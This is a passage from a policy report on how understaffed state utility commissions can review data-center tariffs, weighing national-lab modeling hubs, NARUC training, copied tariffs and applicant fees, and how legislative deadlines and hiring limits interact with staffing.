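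An outside review can change a decision. Kinniburgh reported that a New York climate group raised thousands of dollars for an independent study of National Grid's plan for a heating and cooling network in Brooklyn. The department then told the company to revise the plan significantly. The group reasonably asked why it had to pay for analysis that the state's experts were supposed to provide.

National laboratories are better suited to grid modeling, because the software and skills are much the same in every state. Wisconsin's commission got $170,000 a year for engineering software, partly to run its own studies, according to the Wisconsin Legislative Fiscal Bureau's *Public Service Commission*. If all 50 states spent that much, the total would be $8.5 million a year, and each state would still need people to run the software. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a shared modeling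 hub at a national laboratory that commissions could use for little or nothing. It also notes that the Inflation Reduction Act and the Bipartisan Infrastructure Law gave commissions no money, so commissions would be unwise to count on a hub soon. The laboratories also work for the Energy Department, whose secretary has pushed for faster connections, and some states might hesitate to rely on the laboratories in a dispute over that policy.

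NARUC is the cheapest place to start, and it reimburses travel to some of its training. But staff can't learn from an introduction to data centers whether a particular substation is overloaded. The association also brings regulators together with the industry. Ohio's chair, Jenifer French, joined an advisory board at EPRI in November 2026, according to NARUC's *Press Releases* (2026). EPRI is a research institute that gets much of its money from electric utilities. Its engineers may well be the best people to ask about grid equipment, but they shouldn't be a commission's only source on how much of it to buy.

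Copying a tariff can save a year of work, as it did when New York borrowed Chelan's terms for cryptocurrency miners. But a commission risks copying a number without knowing why another state chose it. AEP Ohio's 25 MW threshold reflects crowded lines in central Ohio, and a state with spare capacity might do better with a higher one. Staff still need enough expertise to decide which terms to change.

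Fees on applicants, which the federation also suggests, raise money without charging households. If a state charged developers $300 for each megawatt they requested, a queue of 30,000 MW would bring in $9 million. If new financial requirements shrank the queue to 13,000 MW, as in Ohio, the same fee would bring in $3.9 million. Because each fee is collected only once, this revenue is better suited to paying consultants than permanent staff. A commission whose budget depended on new applications would also have a reason to welcome speculative ones. The legislature can reduce that risk by putting the money in a fund and setting the commission's budget separately.

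A small commission would probably do best to copy another state's tariff, hire consultants to test the local numbers, and keep two or three permanent employees who understand both. Without those employees, the commission may not notice when the consultants are wrong.

### What staff can change when legislators set the schedule

One objection is that legislators decide what commissions must do and how quickly, so extra staff would change little. Oklahoma's legislature cut the schedule for some cases from 240 days to 180. Nevada's legislature gave its commission five months to set solar rates. *Texas regulator grilled over data center costs* (Webb, 2026) reported that in April 2026 Texas senators attacked the chair of their state's commission for not committing to sweeping changes that year to protect residents from rising power prices.

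Legislators also control hiring. In 2023 Wisconsin's governor asked for 7.5 more positions at the commission, and the legislature approved one, according to the Wisconsin Legislative Fiscal Bureau. Kevin Parker, who chaired the New York Senate's energy committee, told Kinniburgh he doubted that any legislators writing bills asked whether the department had enough staff.

The objection is right about timing. Hiring more analysts can't extend a legal deadline, and Ciulla and colleagues found that commissions have to assign staff to cases with deadlines, which leaves less time for new problems. If a legislature adds five analysts but also ten new duties, the commission will probably have even less time for those problems.

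But staffing can affect what a commission decides even when it meets its deadlines. A commission can finish every case on time by accepting most of what utilities file. Minnesota's small commission has reported issuing 100 percent of its orders within legal deadlines, according to the State of Minnesota's *Revised 2026-27 Biennial Budget* (2025), but that figure doesn't show how closely anyone checked the utilities' numbers.

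Wisconsin is a better test. In March 2025 the utility We Energies proposed special terms for very large customers. According to Insight on Business' *WE Energies rate request for data centers OK’d*, commission staff and outside parties examined them for a year. The commission then removed an option that it thought would leave other customers paying some of the data centers' costs. It also ordered more reporting and gave itself a way to adjust the terms later. Outside parties may deserve much of the credit, but the commission needed staff who could judge which objections were sound.

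Legislators can also give commissions more time and money. Wisconsin's commission recently got approval to hire 23 more employees to review power plants and lines, according to the Federation of American Scientists. New York's 2026 budget gave the department more time to review rate increases, according to the New York State Senate. Maine's legislature extended its commission's reviews from nine months to a year.

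A commission is more likely to get this help if it can estimate how many more staff it would need to meet a deadline. Oklahoma's division would need a third more people to do 240 days' work in 180, and it was already short of staff. A legislature could require such an estimate before voting on any bill that gives a commission new work or shortens its deadlines.
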